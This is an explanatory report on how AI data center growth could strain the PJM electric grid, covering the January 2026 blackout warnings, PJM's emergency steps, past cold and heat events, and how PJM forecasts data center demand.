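# AI data centers and the risk of rolling blackouts on the PJM power grid

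## What did the January 2026 report say, and what is PJM?

PJM Interconnection is the nonprofit that operates the largest electric grid in the United States, serving 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. Its territory includes Northern Virginia, where data centers are so concentrated that the area is called Data Center Alley. The boom in artificial intelligence is adding more data centers, and a large one can draw as much power as a city. In January 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the strain might force PJM to order rolling blackouts, in which utilities cut power to groups of customers in turn to keep the whole grid from failing.

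### The article and its voices

The article is dated 13 January 2026. The next day, *The blame game* (2026), a newsletter from the advocacy group American Energy Alliance, reprinted its opening. In that excerpt, the Journal itself warned that demand could exceed what the grid can supply at its busiest times, which "could force PJM to call for rolling blackouts" during heat waves or deep freezes. It attributed the risk to data centers adding demand and older power plants closing faster than companies could build new ones.

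PJM expected demand to grow by an average of 4.8 percent a year for ten years, according to The Independent's *East coast could soon get rolling blackouts during summer*, the fullest account of the article in another newspaper. At that rate, yearly electricity use would be about 60 percent higher after ten years. The figure came from PJM's 2025 forecast of yearly energy use, and PJM has since raised it to 5.3 percent, as Power Magazine reported. Whether this growth leads to a shortage depends on how fast supply grows.

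David Mills, the chairman of PJM's board, was calmer. He acknowledged "reliability challenges" but said "they are not unsolvable". Mills became interim chief executive that same month, and PJM gave him the job permanently on 1 May (PJM, 2026).

The most quoted line came from Mark Christie, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the federal agency that regulates PJM, who had since left the commission. He told the Journal that he had once thought the danger distant, but now "the reliability risk is across the street". He had given similar warnings before. In testimony to Congress, Christie (2023) described a serious threat "looming on the horizon". In July 2025, at his last meeting as chairman, he put it more strongly than he later did to the Journal, saying of the threat, "It is now here," as Axios (2025) reported. He cited the result of PJM's latest auction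 for future supply, which he took as proof that the region needed new power plants.

The starkest warning came from Joseph Bowring, whose firm, Monitoring Analytics, is the independent monitor of PJM's markets. In a November 2025 complaint, he asked FERC to stop PJM from taking on data centers that it lacked the capacity to serve. Without action, he wrote, PJM would be "allocating blackouts rather than ensuring reliability". The warning is conditional and part of a legal argument for a particular remedy, but it still deserves weight because Bowring's firm doesn't sell power or build data centers.

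In the article, PJM supplied a demand forecast and a reassurance, but did not itself warn of blackouts. It had gone somewhat further in May 2025, when it said for the first time that extreme summer heat could leave it short of "required reserves", according to Bloomberg's *Largest US Grid Warns Extreme Heat May Trigger Supply Crunch* (2025). Those reserves are a safety margin, and a grid can dip into them without cutting off anyone's power. Less than two weeks after the article, during a severe cold snap, PJM asked the Department of Energy for emergency powers to head off a possible need for rolling blackouts, as Bloomberg's *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households* (2026) reports.

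On 6 May, Mills wrote to the companies and officials who deal with PJM that "the current situation is not tenable", according to Bloomberg's *Biggest US Grid Must Redesign to Cope With AI Boom, CEO Says* (2026). He meant that the market as it stood could not both secure enough supply and shield households from soaring bills. The next day, PJM announced that it had "adequate resources" for the summer, in the headline of a release in its *Announcements & News Releases*. The two statements are compatible because Mills was discussing the design of the market over years, while the release covered a single season. Together, PJM's statements treat rolling blackouts as an emergency to prepare for, without predicting that they will happen.

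Jennifer Hiller, a Journal reporter who had been covering PJM, was also more cautious than the headlines that followed. A week after the story, in the newspaper's podcast episode *The Power Grid's AI Problem* (2026), she said that the risk was rising but was limited to a small number of very hot or very cold hours each year, and that she did not expect an era of rolling blackouts.

The people in the story also disagreed about whom to blame. Manu Asthana, who left as PJM's chief executive at the end of 2025, complained that plants would not get built if they met "a hostile siting and permitting regime". The Journal noted that Illinois, Michigan, Maryland and other states had closed some coal and gas plants to reduce carbon emissions. Hiller added that the region had earlier had years of excess generation and cheap power, which made some plants unprofitable and led them to shut. The Data Center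 Coalition, a trade group for the technology companies, denied that its members had caused the problem and pointed to years of underinvestment in the grid.

### What PJM does

PJM began in 1927, when three utilities in Pennsylvania and New Jersey linked their systems. Two Maryland utilities joined in 1956, and the power pool took the name PJM. It now covers Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states: Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and North Carolina in the east, and Ohio, Michigan, Indiana, Illinois, Kentucky and Tennessee farther west.

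PJM directs the power plants and high-voltage lines on its grid but owns none of them. It compares its role to that of air traffic controllers, who direct planes that belong to others. The high-voltage lines carry electricity long distances from power plants to local substations, where utilities take over and deliver it to homes and businesses. Because a grid can store very little electricity, PJM's operators match the plants' output to customers' use minute by minute. PJM also runs the markets in which plant owners sell their power, studies proposed plants before they connect, and plans new transmission lines for other companies to build.

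Those other companies are its members, and they have a say in its rules. They vote in five blocs with equal shares of the voting power, according to Pennsylvania House's *Understanding Energy* (2025): owners of power plants, owners of transmission lines, local distributors, other suppliers, and large customers, a bloc that also includes some state consumer advocates. Their interests differ because high prices, for example, help plant owners but hurt factories. In late 2025 the members considered 12 proposals for dealing with data centers, and none won the required supermajority in an advisory vote, according to PA Environment Daily's *PJM Interconnection* (2026), which reprints PJM's review of the year. PJM's board then had to write its own plan.

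### Who controls what

A plan from PJM's board remains a proposal until FERC accepts it. FERC regulates wholesale electricity markets and the transmission of power between states, and PJM gets its authority from FERC. Leaving PJM, as the governors of Pennsylvania, Virginia and Maryland have threatened to do, would also require federal approval, according to Newser's *AI Data Centers Strain Nation's Largest Power Grid* (2026).

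Utilities that join PJM still own their transmission lines but hand over operational control, according to FERC. They also run the local networks, deal with customers and send the bills. Whether they own power plants depends on the state. Until about 30 years ago, the typical American utility owned everything from the generator to the meter. After prices rose in the 1980s and 1990s, many states barred utilities from owning plants, according to Grist. In those states, a utility that expects a shortage can't build a plant itself. Someone else has to decide that a new plant would be profitable, and that decision depends largely on prices in PJM's markets.

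States have powers that PJM lacks. With local authorities, they decide where power plants and transmission lines can go and whether they get permits. They set their own clean energy goals, which can make coal plants close sooner. They also regulate what utilities charge, and some have begun to set special terms for data centers. Virginia has a rate class that requires large customers to pay for 85 percent of their transmission capacity while they are still building up to full use, according to Harvard's Belfer Center.

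The division between federal and state authority matters a good deal for blackouts. According to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), FERC in October 2026 rejected PJM's plan to cut power to some large data centers first in a shortage, leaving the matter largely to the states.

In an emergency, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Department of Energy issue temporary orders that override the usual rules. In 2026 the department used this authority to let PJM call on data centers and other large customers to switch to their backup generators, which frees grid power for everybody else. PJM could take that step only as a last resort before rolling blackouts, as Utility Dive noted of the order in May. In its order of 30 June, the Department of Energy (2026) put the country's readily available backup generation at "tens of gigawatts".

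### Power, energy and reserves

A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, and a megawatt is a million watts. One megawatt is typically enough for about 800 homes in PJM's territory, so a data center that draws a gigawatt uses about as much power as 800,000 homes.

Watts measure the rate at which a customer draws electricity. Energy is that rate multiplied by time, usually measured in megawatt-hours. A one-gigawatt data center running at full power all year would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours (1,000 megawatts times 8,760 hours). An air conditioner may use little energy over the year, but it uses nearly all of it on hot days, when everybody else's is running too.

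Whether the lights stay on depends on the hottest and coldest hours. A grid has to be able to serve the highest demand expected, called peak demand, so spare power in April doesn't help in July, according to a handbook from CAPS (2024), a group of consumer advocates in PJM's states. As of May 2025, PJM's record peak was still 165.6 gigawatts, set in 2006, according to Bloomberg. The Journal's 4.8 percent growth figure is for energy over a whole year, and PJM expects its summer peak to grow more slowly.

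PJM has about 182 gigawatts of generating capacity to meet a peak of that size, according to the American Public Power Association. The margin is smaller than it looks because the plants are never all available at once. Machines break down, gas supplies can fail in a freeze, and solar panels produce nothing after dark. Owners also take plants out of service for maintenance. For 18 May 2026, a day of unseasonable heat, PJM expected plants totaling more than 40 gigawatts to be offline for planned work.

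For this reason PJM buys capacity separately from energy. Energy is the electricity a plant delivers. Capacity is a commitment to be able to deliver it when the grid needs it. PJM buys most of this capacity at auction, for a future year that runs from June to May. Plant owners offer capacity at a price, and so do customers willing to cut their use on request. PJM counts only a plant's accredited capacity, which is the part of its output that PJM thinks it can rely on in the riskiest hours. It accepts the cheapest offers first, and all the winners in an area receive the same price, expressed in dollars per megawatt per day. At $100, a plant with 1,000 accredited megawatts would earn $36.5 million a year before selling any energy. Utility customers ultimately pay for this. When capacity runs short, the price rises, which is supposed to persuade investors to build more.

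PJM aims to buy more capacity than it expects customers to need at the peak, and the extra is called the reserve. With an expected peak of 100 gigawatts and a reserve target of 20 percent, a grid would want 120 gigawatts of plants. For the year beginning in June 2027, PJM's target was 20 percent, and the auction in December 2025 secured 14.8 percent, according to Charles River Associates, a consulting firm. The gap was 6.6 gigawatts of accredited capacity. This means PJM would have less spare capacity if a heat wave and a run of plant failures happened at the same time. It doesn't mean that 6.6 gigawatts' worth of customers will lose power, because the auction still bought more than the expected peak. After the auction, PJM also lowered its demand forecast for that year, which narrowed the expected gap.

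### Data Center Alley

Northern Virginia became a hub in the early years of the commercial internet, when many networks met there to exchange traffic. Data centers can respond faster when they are close to those connections and to each other. They were also drawn by customers. A 2024 Nexus Media News article listed the area with Dallas and Silicon Valley as places where demand for data center services was especially strong. Developers also compare tax incentives when choosing a location. The same article reported that access to electricity had become at least as important as closeness to customers, which helps explain why projects are now spreading to other parts of PJM's territory.

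The cluster is large enough to disturb the grid by itself. On 22 July 2026, data centers in Northern Virginia abruptly dropped off the grid, removing 3.8 gigawatts of demand (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). By the rule of thumb above, that equals the use of about three million homes. PJM called it the largest event of its kind in its history. Developers had also asked Dominion Energy, the main utility in the area, for more than 40 gigawatts for new data centers, roughly twice the capacity of its Virginia network at the end of 2024, according to Slashdot's *America's Biggest Power Grid Operator Has an AI Problem* (2026), a summary of the Journal article. A request does not commit a developer to build, and developers often approach several utilities about one project.

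Data centers run day and night because people use online services at all hours, training an AI model can take weeks of continuous computing, and the chips cost so much that owners don't like to leave them idle. They keep drawing power on the hottest July afternoons and before dawn in a January freeze, unlike offices that empty in the evening or schools that close for the summer. They also draw power in mild months, when power plant owners count on low demand to make repairs.

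## How would a rolling blackout come about?

PJM's operators keep the grid's frequency steady by balancing supply and demand. The turbines in power plants spin in step, which gives American alternating current a frequency of 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz. When customers draw more power than the plants supply, the difference comes from the energy stored in the spinning machines. They slow down, and the frequency falls across the whole connected grid.

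Small dips in frequency happen all the time, but deep ones can damage machinery. According to PJM's emergency manual for operators (2026), power plants begin to disconnect at 57.5 hertz. Each plant that disconnects worsens the shortage and lowers the frequency further, until the grid collapses. Automatic switches cut demand well before the frequency falls that far. In the Mid-Atlantic part of PJM, they cut off a tenth of demand at 59.3 hertz, another tenth at 58.9 and another at 58.5. In a rolling blackout, operators deliberately disconnect customers before the automatic switches act, while they can still choose which ones.

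A shortage in PJM also pulls in extra power from neighboring systems at first, because PJM is part of the Eastern Interconnection, a grid that covers most of eastern North America and shares a single frequency. PJM's rules allow this only for as long as operators need to correct the problem. In a big storm, the neighboring systems may be short of power too.

### PJM's emergency steps

PJM's manual lists measures roughly in order from least to most severe. Dispatchers can skip measures or change their order.

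The first notice can come days ahead. In June 2026 PJM added a "capacity advisory", which it typically issues three to five days ahead when it expects supply to be close to what it needs. PJM noted that, with plants retiring and demand growing, reserves could now run short in weather too mild to trigger its usual heat and cold alerts. PJM issues further alerts a day or more ahead, and plant owners respond by postponing maintenance and risky tests.

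On the day, PJM recalls power it is exporting and then calls on demand response customers, who have agreed to cut their use in return for payment. They get 30, 60 or 120 minutes' notice, and the cuts are mandatory. PJM saves its second call for customers who cut their use by running their own generators, under permits that allow this only in an emergency.

After demand response, PJM calls for maximum generation. It orders plants to run above their normal economic limits, buys emergency power from anyone who has it, and recalls more exports. If losing those exports would force a neighboring grid into blackouts, PJM tries to be flexible about recalling them, unless it needs the power to prevent its own blackouts.

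Next, power plants and utilities switch off lights and equipment they can do without, which saves a small amount of power. If the Department of Energy has allowed it, PJM then turns to backup generators at data centers and other large sites, starting in the areas that are short of power. The generators have to take over within 15 minutes.

After that, PJM has few options left. It warns utilities to prepare to cut off customers, and it can order them to lower the voltage on their local networks by 5 percent, which makes some equipment draw less power. Most customers don't notice. In recent tests, lowering the voltage reduced demand by only 0.7 percent, which would be about 1.1 gigawatts at a peak of 160 gigawatts. The last step is a "manual load dump", an order to utilities to disconnect customers. PJM last cut off customers for lack of capacity during the winter freeze of 1994.

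### Who loses power, and for how long

PJM decides how much demand has to go and in which zones of its territory. The utilities choose the neighborhoods.

PJM is not allowed to cut off customers in one zone solely because another zone lacks capacity. Its software therefore identifies which zones are short and divides the cut among them according to the size of each shortage. A zone that relies heavily on power plants elsewhere seems more exposed to blackouts than one with plenty of its own.

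Each utility then has five minutes to shed at least the amount PJM has asked for. It remotely switches off local circuits, and everyone on a circuit loses power together. Utilities' plans must give priority to hospitals, police and fire stations, emergency call centers, wastewater plants and telecommunications. They must also protect the supply to power plants, substations and the equipment that moves natural gas, because cutting those off would make the shortage worse. A house that shares a circuit with a hospital will probably keep its power.

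According to the public statement PJM has drafted for rolling blackouts, each group's outage lasts between 15 minutes and an hour. Under the manual, utilities should rotate outages "when feasible", but a very large shortage can make that impossible. Utilities also try not to cut power to circuits that have automatic low-frequency switches, which they need as a last defense, so fewer circuits are available for rotation.

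### Sudden failures and local faults

The steps above suit a shortage that operators can foresee, such as one caused by a forecast heat wave. A large plant can also fail without warning, so PJM keeps enough reserves that can respond within ten minutes to cover the largest single loss on its system. If several things fail at once, PJM can order every plant to start and all demand response to act immediately. If the frequency still falls too far, the automatic switches cut people off without rotation or notice. The loss of 3.8 gigawatts of data center demand in July 2026 caused the opposite problem, a sudden excess of supply.

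A local fault can force a blackout even when the region has plenty of power. If a line or transformer is so overloaded that it may fail immediately, operators have about five minutes to reduce the flow, and disconnecting customers may be the only way. This happened near Baltimore on 11 August 2025, when equipment failures at a substation put up to 1,200 megawatts of demand at risk, according to PJM's review of that year. PJM called on all the demand response in the area and eventually ordered a cut of about 20 megawatts for 28 minutes to avoid much wider outages in the city. More power plants elsewhere would not have helped. The January 2026 warnings were about the other kind of blackout, caused by a shortage of supply across the region.

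### Why heat and cold are the danger

Power plants regularly break down. Over the 13 months to mid-2025, PJM had an average of 9.7 gigawatts out of service because of unplanned failures, or 4.9 percent of its plants (PJM 2025). Extreme weather causes more failures in the same hours that it raises demand. Unplanned outages were between 18.1 and 19.4 gigawatts in the heat of early July 2026, according to S&P Global, and reached about 46 gigawatts in the freeze of December 2022.

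In a heat wave, grid operators call on older plants that seldom run and can struggle to operate for long stretches, as Grid Status' *Early Season Heat Stressed The Eastern Interconnection* explains. Environmental limits restrict the use of others.

Cold is harder on the system, mainly because of natural gas. Coal plants store fuel on site, while most gas plants burn gas as it arrives by pipeline. In a freeze, homes need more gas for heating just as ice shuts down wells and processing equipment. Pipes and instruments at the power plants freeze too. Many plants tend to fail together because they depend on the same gas fields and are exposed to the same cold front.

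### Texas, February 2021

The worst American case was in Texas, where the main grid is largely separate from its neighbors and so could import little power. During a week of severe cold, an average of 34 gigawatts of generation was out for more than two days, according to the official FERC and NERC inquiry, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the grid.) The lost generation equaled nearly half of the state's record winter demand of 69.9 gigawatts.

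In the 2021 Texas winter storm, grid frequency fell to 59.3 hertz, the level at which the first automatic switches in PJM's Mid-Atlantic zones would act. According to *2021 Cold Weather*, by NERC's Coleman, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to disconnect up to 20 gigawatts of demand, and the order lasted 70.5 hours. It was the largest deliberate cut in the country's history. *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*, in American City & County, reports that more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. Those longest outages were not rotated among customers, as they would be in a rolling blackout. More than 200 people died because of the storm.

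FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities* reports that the inquiry found frozen equipment at power plants was the main cause, followed by problems with the gas supply. Most of the equipment failed at temperatures it was supposed to withstand. The blackouts then made themselves worse, because utilities cut power to some gas wells and processing plants, many of which nobody had identified as critical. MMUA's *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages* adds that because these facilities had not been identified, investigators could not work out how much of the damage the power cuts to them caused.

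That year, PJM changed its rules to bar critical gas facilities from signing up for demand response. It also checked that its utilities were ready to rotate outages.

### Winter Storm Elliott, December 2022

PJM had its own close call at Christmas 2022. It had expected more than enough capacity for the winter, and 99 percent of plant owners had confirmed completing a cold-weather checklist, according to its *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023).

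At the worst hour, 7 a.m. on 24 December, about 46 gigawatts of generation had failed. This was 24 percent of PJM's capacity, and gas plants made up about 70 percent of the loss, as Utility Dive reported from PJM's findings. Of the plants that had not run for four weeks, 70.5 percent had an unplanned outage. PJM had recommended test runs before the winter but did not require them.

PJM sent emergency power to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a neighboring system, on the morning of 23 December. By 4 p.m. it was cutting exports, and at 5:30 p.m. it called for demand response and maximum generation, according to a timeline by PJM (2023). It ended these measures at 10 p.m. The next day, PJM asked the public to save electricity from 4 a.m. and called on all its demand response 20 minutes later, according to a chronology from NAESB, an energy standards body. At 7:15 a.m. PJM warned utilities that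 it might have to reduce voltage, and it kept the warning in place for 11 hours.

PJM went no further than that warning, and none of its customers lost power to a deliberate cut. The warning is the fifth of ten steps in the current manual. PJM had less room left than that suggests, because the remaining five steps offered little relief short of disconnecting customers.

Two affiliated Kentucky utilities outside PJM, LG&E and KU, did order rolling blackouts, the first in their history. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) listed among the causes failures at the utilities' own plants and imports that stopped because PJM and the Tennessee Valley Authority were also short of power. Across the eastern grid, 90.5 gigawatts of generation failed, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC, NERC Reveal Disturbing Details from Winter Storm Elliott Inquiry*. Imports are least dependable in this kind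 of storm because neighboring grids may be short of power too.

During Winter Storm Elliott, demand was high for a holiday weekend but far below the record. It must have stayed under 139 gigawatts, because it is not among the six highest winter peaks that PJM lists. PJM's planning studies had assumed that the risk of a shortage was greatest when demand peaked, usually in summer. Elliott showed that a grid with enough capacity for a July afternoon may still run short on a December morning.

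The plants that fell short had accepted payment to be available. On average they delivered 27 percent of what they had committed to provide, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Report Stakeholder Session* (2023). PJM imposed $1.8 billion in penalties, which the owners contested.

Power plants have performed better in cold weather since then. PA Environment Daily (2024) reported that unplanned outages peaked at 16.1 gigawatts during a cold spell in January 2024, and that gas plants did noticeably better. In January 2025, PJM met a record winter demand of 143.9 gigawatts while exporting 8 gigawatts. New national rules on preparing plants for the cold took effect that October. Even so, PJM sought emergency powers again in January 2026.

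### The June 2025 heat wave

PJM had forecast a peak of 154 gigawatts for the summer of 2025, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Exceeds Forecast Summer Peak Load During June Heat Wave*. Demand passed 160 gigawatts in the first week of summer. *Hot Weather Operations* (Hatch, 2025), a review by a PJM dispatch manager, gives the first estimate of the peak as 162.4 gigawatts. PJM later lowered it to about 161.3 gigawatts, still the third-highest summer peak it had recorded by then.

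Outages of all kinds totaled 17.9 gigawatts, or 9.65 percent of PJM's plants. On 24 June PJM called on about 3.8 of the roughly 7.1 gigawatts of demand response it expected to have available. It also recalled some exports. That evening the wholesale price of electricity hit $3,700 per megawatt-hour (PJM, 2025), compared with a few tens of dollars in an ordinary hour. PJM repeatedly ran short of the reserves it aims to hold.

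Even so, PJM used only the first of the ten steps and left about half of its demand response unused. Demand was more than 20 gigawatts higher than during Elliott, yet it was further from a blackout because far fewer plants had failed.

### An illustration

As a simplified example, suppose PJM has 180 gigawatts of installed supply, a peak demand of 160 gigawatts and 7.8 gigawatts of demand response, and every customer who promised to cut their use does so. The table shows what happens as more plants fail.

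| Share of supply out | Supply left (GW) | Surplus or shortage at the peak (GW) | After demand response (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 171.0 | +11.0 | +18.8 |
| 10% | 162.0 | +2.0 | +9.8 |
| 15% | 153.0 | −7.0 | +0.8 |
| 20% | 144.0 | −16.0 | −8.2 |
| 24% | 136.8 | −23.2 | −15.4 |

If 10 percent of supply were out, close to the rate in June 2025, PJM could lose another 9.8 gigawatts (about ten large plants) before it had to disconnect anyone. Outages would then total 27.8 gigawatts, or 15.4 percent of supply.

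The bottom row's combination of a summer peak and Elliott's failure rate is unlikely. It is more plausible that Elliott's failure rate would coincide with record winter demand of about 144 gigawatts. Supply would then fall 7.2 gigawatts short, and demand response would cover the gap with only 0.6 gigawatts to spare.

Real operators could gain a little more room by importing power, running backup generators and lowering voltage. But they would also want to hold some plants in reserve in case another broke down, and holding back 3 gigawatts would shrink the cushion from 9.8 gigawatts to 6.8. The example also counts solar panels at full output, although demand in June 2025 peaked at about 6 p.m., when the sun was getting lower.

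New data centers raise peak demand. If they added 5 gigawatts to it and nobody built new supply, the cushion at a 10 percent outage rate would fall from 9.8 gigawatts to 4.8, and PJM would reach the tipping point with 12.7 percent of its supply out instead of 15.4 percent.

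## How fast does PJM expect demand to grow?

PJM expects data centers to add far more than the 5 gigawatts in that example. In its current forecast, from January 2026, the summer peak rises by about 66 gigawatts in ten years.

### Where the 4.8 percent comes from

The Journal's growth figure comes from the forecast that PJM (2025) published on 24 January 2025. PJM expected the summer peak to grow by an average of 3.1 percent a year over the next ten years, the winter peak by 3.8 percent and yearly energy use by 4.8 percent.

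PJM expected annual energy use to rise from 833 million megawatt-hours in 2025 to 1,328 million in 2035, an increase of about 60 percent, or 4.8 percent a year compounded. It expected the summer peak to grow more slowly, at 3.1 percent a year, rising 36 percent from 154 gigawatts to 210.

The two rates differ because data centers run around the clock. Annual use of 833 million megawatt-hours averages 95 gigawatts, well below the summer peak of 154. PJM expected average demand to rise by 56.5 gigawatts by 2035 and the summer peak to rise by almost the same amount, 55.8 gigawatts, which is consistent with most of the new customers running constantly. That is a 59 percent increase in average demand but only a 36 percent increase in the peak. The analytics firm Modo Energy also attributes the difference to steady demand, which raises consumption in quiet hours by a larger percentage than on a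 summer afternoon.

Growth in peak demand matters more for the risk of blackouts. PJM expected the peak to reach 210 gigawatts in 2035. Mistaking 4.8 percent for the peak's growth rate would give 246 gigawatts, which is 36 gigawatts above PJM's forecast.

### The forecast of January 2026

On 14 January 2026, the day after the Journal's article, PJM replaced that forecast with one that raised all three growth rates (PJM, 2026). The table compares the new rates with earlier forecasts. The 2021 figure comes from Behr (2026), *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand*, and the 2024 figures come from PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Publishes 2024 Long-Term Load Forecast*.

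| Year of forecast | Summer peak, growth per year | Winter peak, growth per year | Yearly energy, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2024 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 2025 | 3.1% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 2026 | 3.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% |

PJM expects its summer peak to grow by 3.6 percent a year, from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 222 in 2036. That is a 42 percent increase, and the 2036 peak would be about a third higher than the record set in 2006. PJM expects the winter peak to grow by 49 percent, to 205 gigawatts in the winter of 2035–36, and yearly energy use to grow by 68 percent. The winter peak grows by a larger percentage mainly because it starts from a lower level, as the two peaks rise by nearly the same amount, 67 gigawatts in winter and 66 in summer.

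The 2021 forecast of 0.3 percent annual growth was also for the summer peak, so it should be compared with the 3.6 percent figure, not with 4.8 or 5.3 percent. At 0.3 percent a year, a peak of 150 gigawatts grows by less than 5 gigawatts in a decade, so anyone relying on that forecast would have seen little need to build a power plant. Much of the change came between the 2024 and 2025 forecasts, when PJM raised its estimate for the summer of 2030 by 16 gigawatts.

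The January 2026 forecast also lowered the estimates for the next few years, which is why some headlines reported a cut. PJM reduced the expected peak for the summer of 2027 from about 164 gigawatts to about 160, according to *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2026) shows that the winter estimates fell further, by about 7.1 gigawatts for 2029. The new forecast stays below the old one through 2032 and then moves above it. By the summer of 2040, it is about 18.6 gigawatts higher.

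PJM attributed the cuts to its near-term forecast to fewer electric vehicles, a weaker economic outlook and stricter vetting of data center projects. It lowered the expected peak for summer 2026 by 1.6 percent, and large loads such as data centers accounted for 0.7 percentage points of that, according to Power Magazine. The stricter vetting therefore explains less than half of the cut.

Lower near-term estimates also make the growth rate look higher, because growth starts from a smaller number. If PJM had kept its earlier estimate of about 159 gigawatts for 2026, its forecast of 222 gigawatts in 2036 would imply growth of 3.4 percent a year instead of 3.6.

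### The model for ordinary demand

PJM forecasts data center demand separately from all other demand. For homes, offices and factories, it uses a statistical model, which PJM's *2026 Long-Term Load Forecast Supplement* (2026) describes in detail.

PJM first estimates how much electricity each kind of customer uses and why. For homes, it multiplies the number of customers by average use, which it divides into heating, cooling and everything else. The inputs include household income, household size, and how common and efficient different appliances are. For offices and shops, PJM relies on employment, economic output and the working-age population, and for factories, it relies on industrial output. It buys the economic forecasts from Moody's Analytics.

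PJM then relates these estimates to actual demand. For each zone of its territory, it uses 24 equations, one for every hour of the day, that link demand to temperature, humidity, wind, cloud cover, the day of the week and the season. PJM fitted the equations to records from January 2016 to August 2025. It accounts separately for rooftop solar panels, home batteries and electric vehicles.

Third, PJM runs the equations on past weather. It uses the weather from each year from 1994 to 2024 and also shifts it by up to six days in either direction, so that a heat wave that fell on a weekend can fall on working days. This makes 13 versions of each of the 31 years, or 403 scenarios for every future year. PJM ranks the resulting peaks and uses the middle one as its forecast.

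PJM designs its forecast so that the peak should exceed it about half the time. Demand in the June 2025 heat wave exceeded the forecast, but that alone does not show that PJM had underestimated growth. To study emergencies, PJM uses a higher figure that only a tenth of the scenarios exceed.

PJM assumes that future weather will resemble the past three decades, with no explicit adjustment for climate change. If summers keep getting hotter, its summer forecast is probably somewhat too low. This error is likely to be small compared with the uncertainty about data center demand, which is hard to predict from the past 30 years.

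### How PJM adds data centers

PJM has no queue of its own for data centers that want to connect, so it depends on utilities to tell it about them. Every July it asks utilities to report large changes in demand that its model would miss. By early September, utilities send requests to include these changes in the forecast, and they present the requests to a PJM committee that month. PJM reviews them in October and November and publishes the forecast around January.

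Adding the requests to the model's results would count some data center growth twice. Past demand includes existing data centers, so the model would project their growth, and the requests would cover much of the same growth. PJM therefore subtracts existing data centers from the historical records, forecasts the remaining demand, and adds back the total for data centers, old and new. Mooney (2026), in *Incorporating Data Center Loads in PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*, illustrated this with a made-up zone where data centers reach 550 units of demand in the final year. If PJM had not adjusted the historical records, the trend would already have included 240 of those units.

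PJM turned down requests to add some factories to its forecast because the model already includes growth in industrial output. For example, it left out an electric vehicle battery plant in the Chicago area.

### Firm and non-firm requests

For the 2026 forecast, PJM classified proposed data centers as "firm" or "non-firm." A project is firm if the customer has made a binding commitment to build it and pay for its electricity, or if the utility has committed to building the transmission equipment it needs. PJM can sometimes accept the utility's own construction plan as evidence of the utility's commitment, though such a plan seems weaker than a customer's signed contract. Projects with only a preliminary agreement or a feasibility study are non-firm.

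PJM doesn't discount firm projects for the chance that they will fall through. Data centers usually draw less than the maximum they request, so PJM assumes they will draw 70 percent of it unless a utility has evidence for another figure. It also assumes that a new data center takes at least three years to reach full demand.

PJM discounted non-firm projects much more heavily than firm ones, according to *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025). In most zones, it counted none of their demand for years before 2030. For 2030 onward, it halved their demand unless the utility had already done so, and in most of these zones it then reduced the figure further to fit national projections.

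Suppose a developer wants 1,000 megawatts for a data center that opens at the start of 2027. If the project is firm, PJM counts 700 megawatts, in 2030 at the earliest. If it is non-firm, PJM counts nothing until 2030 and then at most 350 megawatts, before any reduction to fit the national projections.

PJM made exceptions for two of the largest utilities. It accepted American Electric Power's (AEP's) total for non-firm projects because AEP, whose territory includes Columbus, Ohio, had already cut its customers' requests by more than half. It treated Dominion Energy's entire forecast as firm because it did not exceed the demand Dominion had under contract. Much of PJM's forecast therefore depends on how well these two utilities estimate their customers' demand.

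For the national check, PJM estimated that its territory had about 40 percent of the country's data centers in 2025. It compared the requests with public projections, including those of the consulting firms McKinsey, Deloitte and Boston Consulting Group, and concluded that the projections were consistent with growth of up to about 30 gigawatts in its territory between 2025 and 2030. The non-firm requests far exceeded what would fit within that total. This check guards against utilities being more optimistic than everyone else, but not against the national projections being too high.

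Only firm projects can affect how much capacity PJM buys at auction, so which projects count as firm also affects the size of the shortfall. Critics argue that even the vetted requests are too high, and the rules for 2026 did not settle that dispute.

### How much of the growth comes from data centers, and where

Data centers account for nearly all the growth in demand that PJM expects this decade. PJM's January 2025 forecast showed summer peak demand rising by about 30 gigawatts between 2025 and 2030. A later PJM review put growth in data center demand over the same five years at up to about 30 gigawatts. The comparison is approximate because the two figures come from different rounds of forecasting.

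Growth rates in individual zones also show that a few areas with many data centers raise the rate for the whole grid. In the 2026 forecast, the summer peak grows by 6.4 percent a year in the Pennsylvania territory of the utility PPL, where developers are planning many data centers, but by 0.4 percent around Baltimore and 0.1 percent around Atlantic City. In half of the zones, it grows by 1.6 percent or less.

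Data centers are still a small part of PJM's peak demand. In a review of its forecast accuracy published in May, PJM (2026) put their demand in July 2025 at about 8.2 gigawatts, roughly 5 percent of that summer's peak. It had forecast slightly less, 7.7 gigawatts. The small error is mildly reassuring about PJM's method, but the forecast was only six months old and mostly covered data centers that already existed. The result is therefore little evidence of how well PJM can forecast demand from unbuilt projects.

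The next table shows how PJM expects data center demand to spread. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes 30 gigawatts of growth between 2025 and 2030, the upper end of PJM's estimate.

| Zone | Share of data center demand, 2025 | Share in 2030 | Share in 2035 | Share of growth, 2025–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion (mostly Virginia) | 68.1% | 35.8% | 32.5% | 27% |
| AEP (Ohio and nearby states) | 21.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% | 23% |
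| ComEd (northern Illinois) | 7.6% | 13.3% | 15.6% | 15% |
| PPL (Pennsylvania) | 0% | 12.9% | 9.1% | 16% |
| All others | 3.1% | 15.7% | 19.2% | 19% |

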